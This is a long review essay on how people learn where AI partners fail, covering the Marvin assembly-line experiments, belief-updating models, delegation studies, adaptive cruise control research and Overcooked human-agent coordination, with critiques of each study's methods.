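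It isn't clear whether Bansal and colleagues held accuracy constant in these comparisons. The conclusion of *Beyond Accuracy* refers to systems with "exactly the same accuracy", and the platform made this possible. In a study of updates to Marvin, the researchers raised its accuracy from 80% to 85% without changing its failure rule, which they could have done by showing fewer objects that fit the rule. But *Beyond Accuracy* doesn't give Marvin's accuracy in each condition, and the explanation about specific errors would make most sense if accuracy had changed.

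A longer rule can also help at equal accuracy. With three visible features, a rule with three literals picks out a single kind of object, such as small red circles. Workers can remember that object without working out which of its features matter. With such a rule, the worker in the example would have had the right model after her first mistake. People may find failures easy to learn when they cover few distinct kinds of case, even if the rule describing them is long.

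Earnings alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. A better measure would be each worker's earnings as a share of what a perfect player could have earned from the same objects.

### When failures depend on chance

In the conditions described so far, Marvin failed on every object that fit the rule and on no others. Bansal and colleagues also tested three conditions with a stochastic error boundary. In the two they call *one-sided*, Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects inside the failure region and on none outside it. In the *two-sided* condition, it failed on 85% of the objects inside the region and 15% of those outside.

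The payoffs show what each condition offered a worker who accepted Marvin's label.

| Failure rate outside the region | Failure rate inside the region | Average earned by accepting outside | Average earned by accepting inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4 cents | −16 cents |
| 0% | 85% | 4 cents | −13 cents |
| 0% | 70% | 4 cents | −10 cents |
| 15% | 85% | 1 cent | −13 cents |

In the first three conditions, the share of workers making the right decision rose over time toward 100%, but in the two-sided condition it stayed close to 50%. In his doctoral dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, Bansal (2021) likewise reports that stochastic errors lowered team performance and that two-sided errors lowered it much more.

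Two-sided errors, where Marvin sometimes succeeds inside the failure region and sometimes fails outside it, should be harder to learn from. When the boundary is strict, one correct label for a small square proves that "small" is not the failure rule. With two-sided errors, no single round can prove anything, so a worker has to keep rough counts for each kind of object while also wondering whether there is a rule at all.

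However, these workers also had much less reason to learn. Accepting outside the failure region earned them an average of only 1 cent, a quarter of what it earned in the other conditions, so a cautious worker who always pressed compute would have given up very little. Accepting was also risky, since even a worker who knew the rule perfectly would have about a one-in-six chance of having lost money after 20 acceptances outside the region.

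Small errors of judgment also mattered more. Marvin was right about 85% of objects outside the region, and accepting its answer is the better choice only when that accuracy is above 80%. A worker who estimated 78% would be right, given that estimate, to compute every time, and would seem to have learned nothing about where Marvin fails. She would have to see about 50 objects outside the region before the typical sampling error in her estimate fell to five percentage points, the difference between 85% and 80%.

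The two-sided result may therefore reflect both weak learning and weak incentives. Researchers could separate the two by raising the reward for a correct acceptance in the two-sided condition to about 7.5 cents, which would make accepting outside the region worth about 4 cents again. They could also ask workers to forecast whether Marvin will be right and pay them the same amount for every correct forecast.

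In the one-sided condition with a 70% failure rate, Bansal and colleagues point to rounds where Marvin was right but fewer than half of the workers trusted it. They take this as a sign that random failures make it hard to trust Marvin and learn the correct model. But in some of these rounds, Marvin may have happened to be right about an object inside the failure region. A worker who had learned the rule should still have overridden Marvin there, because accepting its answer in that region loses an average of 10 cents. If the researchers scored each decision by that round's outcome, they would have counted these good decisions as bad ones.

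Stochasticity could also have changed Marvin's overall accuracy. If 20% of objects fit the failure rule in every condition, Marvin would be right 80%, 83%, 86% and 71% of the time, in the order of the table. For Marvin to stay at 80% in the two-sided condition, only about 7% of objects could fit the rule, which would give workers few chances to learn it.

### The workers who were left out

Bansal and colleagues removed workers whose performance was in the bottom quarter, to exclude people who were clicking without trying. This left about 19 of the 25 workers in a typical condition. The exclusion also makes the published learning curves look better than the workers' actual learning, because workers who tried and failed to learn the boundary would also score low.

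The score is a poor way to detect careless workers in this game. Someone who presses compute every time without looking earns zero, while a careful worker who tests one wrong idea after another can finish below zero. Excluding workers with low final scores also raises the average score, even if nobody learned anything. If scores follow a bell curve, dropping the bottom quarter raises the mean by about 0.4 standard deviations.

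The claim in Bansal's dissertation that the gap to perfect play "converges to zero for most users" refers to most of the users who remained. The worker with the small circles shows that a person can learn the boundary, but the averages don't show how many people fail to learn it.

The effect on comparisons between conditions is harder to judge. Removing the lowest quarter from each condition would probably remove more genuine non-learners where the boundary was hard, making hard boundaries look easier than they were. The contrast between one-sided and two-sided errors is probably too large for this exclusion alone to have created. Smaller differences between groups of about 19 people could easily be due to chance.

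### Different failures at equal accuracy

Few researchers have followed up on these experiments by changing only the pattern of an AI's errors. *Beyond Accuracy* appeared in 2019, but in July 2026 *Navigating AI Errors*, in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, still describes little prior research comparing different error patterns.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) held an AI's accuracy at 50% in every condition. They showed 200 people an animation of colored dots for one second. The AI then stated which color had more dots and how confident it was, and the person judged whether it was right. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so people could learn only from the AI's stated confidence and the feedback after each judgment. Each correct judgment earned one cent, which avoids the unequal incentives of the two-sided assembly line.

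The four groups differed only in how the AI's confidence related to its errors. In each group, a single cutoff separated right answers from wrong ones well enough that somebody who knew the cutoff could judge the AI correctly 97% of the time.

| AI's confidence | Best rule | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Right if above 50% | 62% | 86% |
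| Overconfident | Right if above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Right if above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Right if below 50% | 42% | 69% |

The reversed rule is as short as the others and has equally few exceptions, but people learned it much less well. Li and Steyvers classified people as non-learners if they were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. By this standard, 44% of the reversed group were non-learners, compared with less than 15% of each other group. Parsimony and stochasticity therefore cannot be the only things that matter. People also learn a boundary more easily when it resembles what they already expect.

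The exclusion of low scorers could matter a good deal, since dropping the worst quarter of the reversed group would have reduced its share of non-learners from 44% to about 25%.

Li and Steyvers explain the difference with a model of how people interpret the AI's confidence. If the AI states confidence c, a person believes it is right with probability v, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

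Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how much weight they give to its confidence. A positive w means that they trust confident answers more, and a negative w means that they trust them less. After each trial, the person compares v with what happened, counting a right answer as g = 1 and a wrong one as g = 0, and adjusts both numbers. The change in w is

α × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c)),

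where α is a learning rate, which can differ between trials where the AI is right and trials where it is wrong.

People in the reversed group started with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.59. With those values, a person would give an AI that is 90% confident an 87% chance of being right. If the AI turned out to be wrong, that one trial would move w to about −0.37 for people who eventually learned the rule, whose learning rate after such errors averaged 0.50. They would already suspect that high confidence is a bad sign. For non-learners, whose rate averaged 0.015, w would fall only to about 0.56. By the end of the experiment, w averaged −2.15 for learners and 0.01 for non-learners, who had stopped treating confidence as a good sign but hadn't discovered that it was a bad one.

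This setting was easy in most respects. People knew which feature to watch because the screen displayed it, while an assembly-line worker first had to find out whether color, shape or size mattered. Most people still needed dozens of trials to learn a single cutoff.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) also tested failures that people would not expect. In the study, 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on each of several new diagrams, and earned 50 cents if it succeeded with the prompt they wrote.

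More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen errors on hard diagrams bid 25. The difference was not significant (p = 0.16), although Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more.

This doesn't show that people learned both patterns equally well, because the main comparison averages bids over diagrams of different difficulty. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid little for those and more for complex ones, and someone who had learned the opposite should do the reverse. Their average bids could still be the same, as could those of two people who had noticed no pattern. A test of whether people learned the error boundary would compare each person's bids on simple and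 complex diagrams.

Bids were also only slightly lower when the demonstration contained more errors. If people had expected the tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration, their bids should have been 20 cents lower after five errors in ten than after one in ten, but they were only 6 cents lower. This may be partly because people had to write their own prompts and were unsure how well they would do.

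Anthis and colleagues suggest separating two properties of an AI's failures. *Alignment* is how well the failures match what a person expects, and *clarity* is how certain the person is about what the AI can do. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people know what it can do and use it without hesitation. Li and Steyvers's reversed AI had a simple rule but poor alignment. Anthis and colleagues propose next varying how noticeable the pattern of failures is, for instance by linking failures to unusual characters in a diagram's labels or by making them random. Crossing this with task difficulty could show whether people mind unexpected failures in general or only failures they cannot predict.

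The kind of mistake may matter as well as its location. An alarm can miss a danger or sound when there is none, and two equally accurate alarms can differ in which they do more often. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) report in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* that earlier research found misses and false alarms change people's use of automation in different ways. It was unclear whether this was because one kind of error is easier to notice, so they studied the question with a simulated drone task. The assembly-line experiments do not separate the two kinds of error. Marvin could wrongly pass a defective object or wrongly reject a good one, and the worker lost 16 cents either way.

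### When nobody points out the failure

Workers on the assembly line found out that Marvin was wrong as soon as they accepted a bad label. Without such a clear signal, people can miss even a very simple failure rule. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people judged whether images contained more dark or light cells. The AI gave wrong advice on images with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones. People working without the AI misclassified only 4% of these images, while two groups with AI advice misclassified 32% and 35%.

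The images where the AI failed could be described in one line, and people could see the correct answer for themselves, yet many followed the AI anyway. People also varied widely, with standard deviations of 38 and 39 percentage points. Some probably copied most of the AI's mistakes while others copied few or none, rather than the typical participant making errors on a third of these images.

Few experiments so far have given people a fair chance to learn from feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis of research on people working with AI, includes ten studies that gave performance feedback during the main task. Nearly all used classification or prediction tasks, and only one, on translating computer code, asked people to create something.

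Language models are likely to be harder to learn than Marvin. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that small changes in phrasing, length or formatting can make a model fail where it had succeeded. In assembly-line terms, the failure rule has many literals, and the user doesn't know which features of a request to watch. The same model also handles many kinds of task, so users may over-generalize from one to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found that people who had come to rate an AI's accuracy 10 points higher on one task expected it to be 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, although its accuracy differed between tasks.

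Conversation gives people information that the assembly line did not, but it isn't clear whether this helps them learn where an AI fails. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that a long exchange might reveal more about an assistant's competence, but that the assistant's rhetoric, emotional language or appeals to authority might also hide its mistakes. Marvin gave only a label, with no argument that could persuade a worker who distrusted it on small circles to make an exception for a particular one.

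## How fast do people learn an agent, and where does the learning stop?

People begin to revise their view of an agent after the first few results, but in the most detailed experiment they moved only about half as far as the evidence warranted. Few experiments last longer than one session, so where the learning stops is mostly unknown. The speed of learning is also hard to measure, since a rising score may only mean that people are getting better at the game.

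### Learning the game or learning the partner

Suppose three people each play 20 rounds of a cooking game with agent A, and each improves from 60 points to 120. For round 21, a researcher replaces A with agent B, which is just as skilled but has different habits. Newcomers score 60 in their first round with either agent.

| Player | Round 1, with A | Round 20, with A | Round 21, with B |
|---|---|---|---|
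| Ana | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Ben | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Chloe | 60 | 120 | 90 |

The scores with A are identical, so only the change of partner tells these players apart. Ana kept everything she had gained, which means she had learned the game. Ben lost it all, so what he had learned was how to play with A. Chloe lost 30 of the 60 points she had gained, so half of her improvement was partner learning. If S₁, S₂₀ and S₂₁ are a player's scores in those rounds, the share due to partner learning is

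(S₂₀ − S₂₁) / (S₂₀ − S₁).

Real results would be harder to interpret. A player who keeps treating B like A might score only 50, less than a newcomer, so the drop would include the harm from wrong expectations as well as the loss of useful ones. If A and B share some habits, perhaps because they were trained the same way, knowledge of A will still help with B and will look like task learning. Other problems are simpler to handle. One agent may be easier to play with, so researchers can start half the players with B. People may also get tired, so researchers can keep some players with their first agent past round 20. The test also needs scores that rise in the first place, unlike the flat ones from Cramped Room.

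Researchers who study human teams similarly distinguish *taskwork* mental models, which cover the job itself, from *teamwork* mental models, which cover who on the team can do what. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, apply this distinction to AI advice and divide the teamwork part in two. A person needs some idea of how the AI processes information and of where each one's strengths make up for the other's weaknesses. Both kinds of knowledge go out of date when the partner changes. Holstein and Satzger also observe that most research on human-AI collaboration treats the person as fixed and pays little attention to how mental models develop.

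Another way to isolate partner learning is to use a task that people can't get better at, such as the assembly line with its random labels. A third way is to skip scores and ask people after every result how likely the agent is to be right next time.

### Updating an estimate of accuracy

To judge whether people learn quickly or slowly from such results, researchers compare them with an ideal learner. The usual choice is the *Beta-binomial model*, which treats a person's starting belief as if it came from earlier cases. Someone who begins with the equivalent of a successes and b failures expects the agent to be right with probability a / (a + b). After seeing s more successes and f more failures, they should expect

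(a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

A person who starts with the equivalent of 8 successes and 2 failures expects the agent to be 80% accurate. If they then watch it get 5 out of 10 cases right, their new estimate should be 13/20, or 65%. A person who updates half as much would end up near 72.5%.

The sum a + b, often written n₀, measures how firmly the person holds the starting belief. If this person had started with 80 successes and 20 failures, the same ten cases would have moved their estimate only to about 77%. Slow learning can therefore be reasonable if the person had good grounds for their first opinion.

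The model also gives the size of each step. When case t arrives, the estimate should change by

(outcome − current estimate) / (n₀ + t),

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For the person who starts at 80% with n₀ = 10, an initial failure lowers the estimate by 7.3 points, while an initial success raises it by only 1.8. This matters for interpreting a common finding. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. People may well overreact to failures, but an ideal learner who expected an aid to be right most of the time would show the same asymmetry.

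Steps also get smaller as cases accumulate, so even an ideal learner learns quickly at first and then slowly. With n₀ = 10, closing half the gap between the starting belief and the frequency of success takes 10 cases, and closing nine-tenths takes 90.

Everything above is about learning a single accuracy figure. Learning an error boundary takes more evidence, unless the person guesses the rule. If there are four equally common kinds of case and the person estimates accuracy separately for each, they need about 360 cases instead of 90.

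### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas and colleagues compared people with this ideal learner. They recruited 240 adults in the United States to work with what appeared to be one AI assistant on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning one-day trips, and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel, and 90% on pictures.

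Each person did ten trials of each task, for 7,200 trials in all, and the order of the tasks varied. On every trial they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. Either way, they then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right on the next trial. The assistant's errors came at random within each task, so people could learn only how reliable it was on each task, not which sentences or pictures it got wrong.

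To work out n₀ for each person, Biswas and colleagues asked before each task what the person would believe if the assistant's next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were wrong. A person who starts at 80% and replies "82%" and "73%" is behaving as if n₀ were about 10, because the two replies should differ by 1 / (n₀ + 1).

People's estimates moved in the right direction, but the changes were only 0.52 times as large as they should have been under the model. That figure comes from only 3,430 updates because many people's replies to the two questions were inconsistent or otherwise unusable. Looser inclusion rules brought in up to 6,560 updates and gave ratios between 0.47 and 0.49.

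Since n₀ comes from people's own replies, the result means they changed their minds about half as much as they had predicted. They may have been too cautious once the task began, or bad at answering an unusual hypothetical question. Noise in those replies could also pull the measured rate below the true one. The finding is better evidence that people's estimates lag behind what they have seen than that the rate is exactly one half.

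It also doesn't show where the learning would stop. People may take half of each step that the ideal learner takes, in which case they never get more than halfway from their first belief to the truth. Or they may compare each result with their own current estimate and take half the step that this comparison calls for, in which case they keep closing the gap, but very slowly. The table shows a person who starts at 80% with n₀ = 10 and works with an agent that is right half the time.

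| Cases seen | Ideal learner | Half of the ideal learner's steps | Half steps from own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 72.5% | 71% |
| 90 | 53% | 66.5% | 60% |
| 990 | 50% | 65% | 53% |

The two slow learners are almost indistinguishable after ten cases. By case 990, one is close to the truth and the other has long been stuck, but we can't tell from ten trials per task which one people resemble.

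### What carries over to the next task

People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next about 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people form a general impression of the assistant and apply it to unrelated tasks.

General attitudes toward AI explain part of this pattern. People who rate AI highly across tasks will have high beliefs at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if they learned nothing from the first. These attitudes mattered a great deal here. Each extra point on a five-point scale of how readily people trust automation went with a starting belief 8.4 points higher.

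When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points for every 10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.41). This comparison probably understates the carry-over, because someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high opinion will tend to end it with one too, and that works against the pattern the comparison tests for.

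The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task is a better guide, because the researchers controlled it. If that accuracy was 10 points higher, people began the next task with a belief about 0.9 points higher. Experience with one task therefore affected expectations of the next, but much less than the figure of 3 to 4 points suggests. Having previously done the picture questions, where the assistant was right 90% of the time, instead of grammar, where it was right 30% of the time, would raise the starting belief by about 5 points.

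It is also debatable whether this is a mistake. Biswas and colleagues treat complete resetting as the rational standard, but the same assistant did all three tasks, so a person who has just watched it fail at grammar has learned a little about how well it was built. A 5-point shift after a 60-point difference in performance seems a modest inference.

### From belief to delegation

People were more willing to let the assistant answer when they thought it was accurate, and less willing when they were confident in themselves. In a statistical model that included both factors, each 10-point increase in people's belief in the assistant's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and each 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Biswas and colleagues write in their introduction that self-confidence stopped predicting delegation once beliefs were taken into account,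 but in their results it still did (p < 0.001), and their abstract agrees with the results.

Slow learning can therefore lead to poor delegation. Suppose a person expects 70% accuracy on every task, with n₀ = 10, and updates at half the rate. After ten trials of each task, they would estimate the assistant's accuracy at 60% on grammar, 67.5% on travel and 75% on pictures. They would rank the tasks correctly, but their estimates for grammar and pictures would differ by only 15 points when the real difference is 60. They would delegate too much on grammar, where the assistant was usually wrong, and perhaps too little on pictures.

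### What more exposure can and cannot fix

The person in this example has good *sensitivity* (their estimates rise and fall with the assistant's real accuracy) but poor *calibration* (the estimates don't match that accuracy). *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), a study in *Human Factors*, was designed to measure both. It varied how much exposure people had to an automated decision aid and how noticeable the aid's errors were.

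More exposure should improve people's calibration if they are merely slow to learn, but not if they overlook errors. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and a user notices only half of its errors and counts the rest as successes. The user will see an apparent success rate of about 90%, and will become more certain of that wrong figure with more cases.

Noticeability may also explain some apparent differences between kinds of error. In the simulated drone task mentioned earlier, Jackson and colleagues found that misses and false alarms lowered trust by about the same amount when they were equally easy to notice. Outside the laboratory, users usually notice false alarms but can fail to detect misses, so they may have far more evidence about false alarms.

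Learning can also stop because people stop collecting evidence. The participants with the scripted assistant saw its answer on every trial, even when they had chosen to work alone. But people can often find out whether an agent would have succeeded only by relying on it. An agent that is right 80% of the time will make at least two errors in its first three cases for about one user in ten. If those users give up on it and see no more of its work, they will keep underestimating it. Users with a lucky start keep relying on the agent and seeing results that can correct their overestimate, so opinions that are too low last longer than opinions that are too high.

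### The same person and the same agent over several days

Few studies have followed people long enough to observe any of this. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last only one session, so they cannot show whether an effect persists. The experiments described so far are typical. People predicted 14 attacks by a tank, played 20 rounds of Cramped Room, or did ten trials of each task with the scripted assistant. The word-game study in "Why do people read intentions into an agent's arbitrary moves?" compares five games with ten. People can reliably learn a strict and simple failure rule from so few cases, but little else about an agent.

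Longer studies exist, but most are not about how people learn an agent. *Open Questions* mentions research by Riedl and Bogert on chess players who used AI feedback over time. Whether the players improved or stagnated depended on how they used the feedback. This is task learning, because the skill being measured was chess. *Open Questions* also cites work that tracks trust and reliance over repeated legal decisions.

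Studies of chatbots usually collect ratings. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), 24 university students talked with the same voice agent in ten daily sessions. After each session, they filled in a questionnaire that covered topics including how familiar the agent felt, how willing they were to confide in it and how well it seemed to remember them. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session. They may have been learning what it could do, but they also reported feeling closer to it, and people can grow fond of a system without learning anything about its mistakes.

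The closest match to the question comes from driving with adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. It is a much simpler partner than a learned agent in Overcooked, but it fails in particular situations that drivers have to know so they can take over.

In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, people used an advanced driver assistance system (ADAS) in four driving-simulator sessions. One group encountered only routine situations that tested the system's limits, and another also encountered rare ones. Both groups' understanding continued to improve after the first session, so a study that ended there would have underestimated what people can learn.

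In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed 15 drivers using adaptive cruise control over ten drives on real roads. Acceptance of the system leveled off by the second drive and trust by the fifth. Both followed the *power law of learning*, in which improvement is rapid at first and then gradually slows. An ideal Bayesian learner's estimate follows a similar curve, so a curve that looks flat after five drives may still be slowly approaching the true value. Stable trust also doesn't necessarily mean accurate knowledge, because a driver can settle on an opinion of a system before meeting most of the situations where it fails.

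These samples are small. *Designer Driving*, by Kazi, Stanton and colleagues, tracked drivers' trust and their ideas of how cruise control works over ten days in a simulator, with a system that was reliable all, half or none of the time. It had 15 drivers across the three versions, or about five per version if split evenly, and in groups that small one unusual driver can change the result.

The longest of these studies, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models of ADAS Technology*, followed 39 experienced drivers for six months. All had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Researchers tested their understanding at the start, after 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks, and at the end, a schedule that suits learning that is fast at first and slow later. But the drivers used their own cars between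 tests, on different roads and for different amounts of time, so they did not all have the same chance to see the system fail.

Tests spaced like this also combine what people have learned since the last test with what they have forgotten. To measure forgetting, researchers need to test people twice per session, once at the start, before they see the agent again, and once at the end. Suppose a player predicts an agent's failures with 75% accuracy at the end of Monday's session, 65% at the start of Tuesday's and 80% at the end of Tuesday's. She lost 10 points overnight through forgetting and then gained 15. A researcher who tested her only at the end of each day would see a gain of 5 points and conclude that she learns slowly, even though much of her effort on Tuesday went into relearning what she had known on Monday.

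## How do Overcooked players work around a partner's habits?

Overcooked players mostly work around an agent's habits by giving way, adopting the pot or recipe it prefers, or taking over jobs it neglects. The evidence comes largely from researchers' observations and players' comments, because few studies let people play with the same agent for long. In one study that did, players made a growing share of the deliveries themselves, but their teams' scores did not rise.

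### Four habits

In Coordination Ring, the cooks share a loop, so two players walking in opposite directions will meet. Carroll and colleagues noticed that for any given part of the job, their self-play agents usually expected everyone to go clockwise or everyone to go counterclockwise. People had no such preference, and the collisions continued until the person gave way. If an agent never yields, giving way immediately saves both players time. A player who has learned the agent's direction can avoid collisions by walking the same way.

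Another of their agents, trained with a model of human play, was stubborn only some of the time. When it was carrying a plate to collect a soup, it took the shorter path even if a person was in the way. When it was carrying onions, it tended to adapt to the person's route. A player could learn the simple rule of making way when the agent has a plate.

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023), 60 volunteers played with four kinds of agent. In Coordination Ring, players complained most about being unable to get past their partner. As soon as a pot was full, two of the agents tended to fetch a plate and wait beside the pot. They could not find a detour if the player blocked their way to the plates, and once waiting, they would not move to let the player through. A player who knows this can stay off the path to the plates after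 filling a pot, and then go around the other way.

The Asymmetric Advantages layout has two pots, but Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents used only the top one. An agent would stand waiting for the player to deliver a soup from that pot while the player was filling the other. The player can get the agent moving again by emptying the top pot.

Yu and colleagues saw a similar habit in Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots. Three of their four kinds of agent largely ignored the middle pot, even when the player tried to use it. These agents collected an average of 1.3 to 2.0 soups from it per game, compared with 5.6 for the fourth. With these three, the player can fill the middle pot and serve from it themselves.

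Players can't always tell why an agent is waiting. In Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, 25 people tried four agents, and some complained that two of the agents "just stood around the onions and did nothing". A player then has to experiment to find out whether any action will get the agent to move.

*Pursuing one recipe.* In Distant Tomato, another of Yu and colleagues' kitchens, a soup needs either three onions or three tomatoes, and a mixture earns nothing. The tomatoes are farther away, so onion soup is more efficient. The same three kinds of agent had trained with partners that strongly favored onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, these agents added onions and ruined it.

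The simplest solution is to cook onion soup, which also earns more. A player who still wants tomato soup has to get all three tomatoes into the pot before the agent adds an onion.

Yu and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots. The three agents that favored onions averaged only 16 to 23 points per game with this partner, while the fourth agent, which had trained with partners of varied preferences, averaged 278. Real people averaged 314 to 351 points with the three onion agents. Some of these people had probably adapted to the agents, but others may have preferred onions from the start. They also had a chance to learn the agents' habits beforehand, in a practice stage with no time limit.

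### Why scores can hide a bad partner

Players in Coordination Ring scored almost as well with the two agents that blocked them (177 to 185 points on average) as with the one that made way (186 to 189). Yu and colleagues think that all the teams had reached the highest possible score, so the scores didn't show the problem that players complained about.

Carroll and colleagues found smaller differences between agents when they played with real people than with a simulated human partner. They suggest that people worked out how to get good results from the self-play agents, which the simulated partner could not do. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that people can make up for a poor agent by completing the task themselves, so they also asked players to rate and describe their partners.

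Many of these comments were about predictability. Players described one agent as "more deliberate in its actions" and called another inconsistent. Liang and colleagues suspect that the agents players described as erratic had encountered situations unlike those in their training. If so, the players' own unusual moves may have caused some of the behavior that looked random, and playing more conventionally could have made the agents more predictable.

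### Dividing the work without talking

A player who takes over the middle pot has begun to divide the work with the agent. Sarkar and colleagues describe how two cooks might do this without communicating. One cook notices that the other tends to stay near the stove, so the first spends more time preparing ingredients and delivering food.

Suppose a person takes 20 seconds to fill a pot with onions and 10 seconds to serve a finished soup, while the agent takes 10 seconds to fill a pot and 20 seconds to serve. There are enough pots that nobody has to wait for a soup to cook.

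| Arrangement | Time per soup | Soups per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Person fills, agent serves | 20 seconds | 3 |
| Each makes whole soups alone | 15 seconds, on average | 4 |
| Agent fills, person serves | 10 seconds | 6 |

Suppose an Overcooked agent always serves a soup if one is ready and the other player isn't holding a dish, and otherwise fills a pot. Its human partner starts out doing whatever job she sees first. Whenever she happens to pick up a dish, the agent fills a pot with onions, and the pair finishes more soups. She begins to pick up dishes earlier, and before long she does all the serving and the agent does all the filling.

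Only the player adapts here, since the agent's rule never changes. She just has to repeat what worked, without knowing the rule or even which of them is faster at each job. A good division of labor is therefore weak evidence that a player has an accurate mental model of the agent.

The agent's rule also affects how well the team can do. If the agent only served, the person would have to fill every pot, and the team could make at most three soups per minute, however much she learned. She would do better with an agent that only filled pots.

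In Counter Circuit, players can also divide the work by having one fetch onions and put them on the central counter while the other moves them to the pots. One of Liang and colleagues' participants was delighted with this kind of arrangement: "All I did was put onions out and he did the rest". Another complained that a different agent "didn't see the onions on the counter that I had placed". A player can quickly find out whether a partner will use onions left on the counter by putting out a single one first.

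### Twenty episodes with the same agent

The Cramped Room study by McDonald and Gonzalez is one of the few to show how players' roles change over time. They ran it to demonstrate their software for online experiments, and they say it is not a definitive psychological experiment.

The study recruited 29 people to play with an agent and 40 to play in pairs. It excluded people who were almost completely inactive or who were off the web page for most of an episode, leaving 23 people who played with the agent and 18 human pairs. Each person played 20 short episodes with one partner in a session of about 15 minutes. The agent had learned through self-play and delivered about 7.5 soups per episode when playing with a copy of itself.

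The human pairs improved steadily. The scores of human-agent teams did not change significantly, although the person made a growing share of the deliveries. McDonald and Gonzalez suspect that the agent's skill kept people's learning from showing in the scores. The human pairs had to develop a shared strategy from scratch.

This explanation is plausible, but teams with a person still had room to improve, since they delivered substantially fewer soups than two copies of the agent. The kitchen's single pot may help explain why they didn't. A team can't make soups faster than it can fill the pot, let it cook and empty it. If the agent mostly sets the pace of that cycle, the person can take over deliveries without increasing the total. For example, the person might go from one delivery to three while the agent goes from four to two, leaving the total at five.

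Yu and colleagues had a related problem in earlier tests, where people felt uncomfortable with agents much faster than themselves and could contribute little to the score. They slowed the agents down by adding seven idle steps before each action. Slowing the agents in the 20-episode study the same way would make the person's skill matter more.

The comparison with human pairs has other weaknesses. A human pair has two people learning, so its score should rise faster even if people in both groups learn at the same rate. McDonald and Gonzalez recruited the two groups separately, so the people in them may have differed from the start. Before playing, those paired with the agent saw a simulated waiting room, and a questionnaire later asked whether their partner had been a human or an AI. Some may have thought they were playing with a person, who could be expected to adapt to them.

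The payment scheme could also have affected the scores. Players earned a bonus of 3 cents per soup, up to $1.50, or 50 soups. If the bonus counted all the team's soups, a team that averaged five per episode would have reached the maximum after ten episodes and had no financial reason to improve after that. If it counted only the player's own deliveries, players had an incentive to take over the delivering.

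### Why did people take over the deliveries?

There are at least three possible explanations for the change in roles:

- *Compensation.* Players noticed that the agent was bad at delivering soups, perhaps because it kept to a blocked route, and did the job themselves.
- *Preference.* Players enjoyed delivering more than fetching onions, since delivery is what raises the score.
- *Skill.* Players got faster at everything, so they more often reached the finished soup before the agent did.

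McDonald and Gonzalez lean toward preference as the explanation. They write that people seemed more inclined to make deliveries than to put onions in the pot, even though this made no visible difference to the team's performance. But their analysis of roles counted only deliveries, and the person's share of deliveries would rise under all three explanations.

Yu and colleagues use two measures that would be more informative. The *self-delivery ratio* is the share of deliveries a player makes, and the *self-cooking ratio* is the share of ingredients they put in the pot. If a player is switching from cooking to delivering, the first ratio should rise and the second should fall, whereas a player who is getting faster at everything has no reason to do less of the cooking. To tell whether the player is compensating for the agent or just prefers delivering, researchers would need to change the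 agent or the scoring.

| Explanation | Player's share of the cooking | With an agent that delivers well | If points came from adding onions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Falls | Player leaves deliveries to the agent | Player still takes over deliveries |
| Preference | Falls | Player still takes over deliveries | Player takes over the onions |
| Skill | Stays level or rises | Player still takes over deliveries | Player does more of both jobs |

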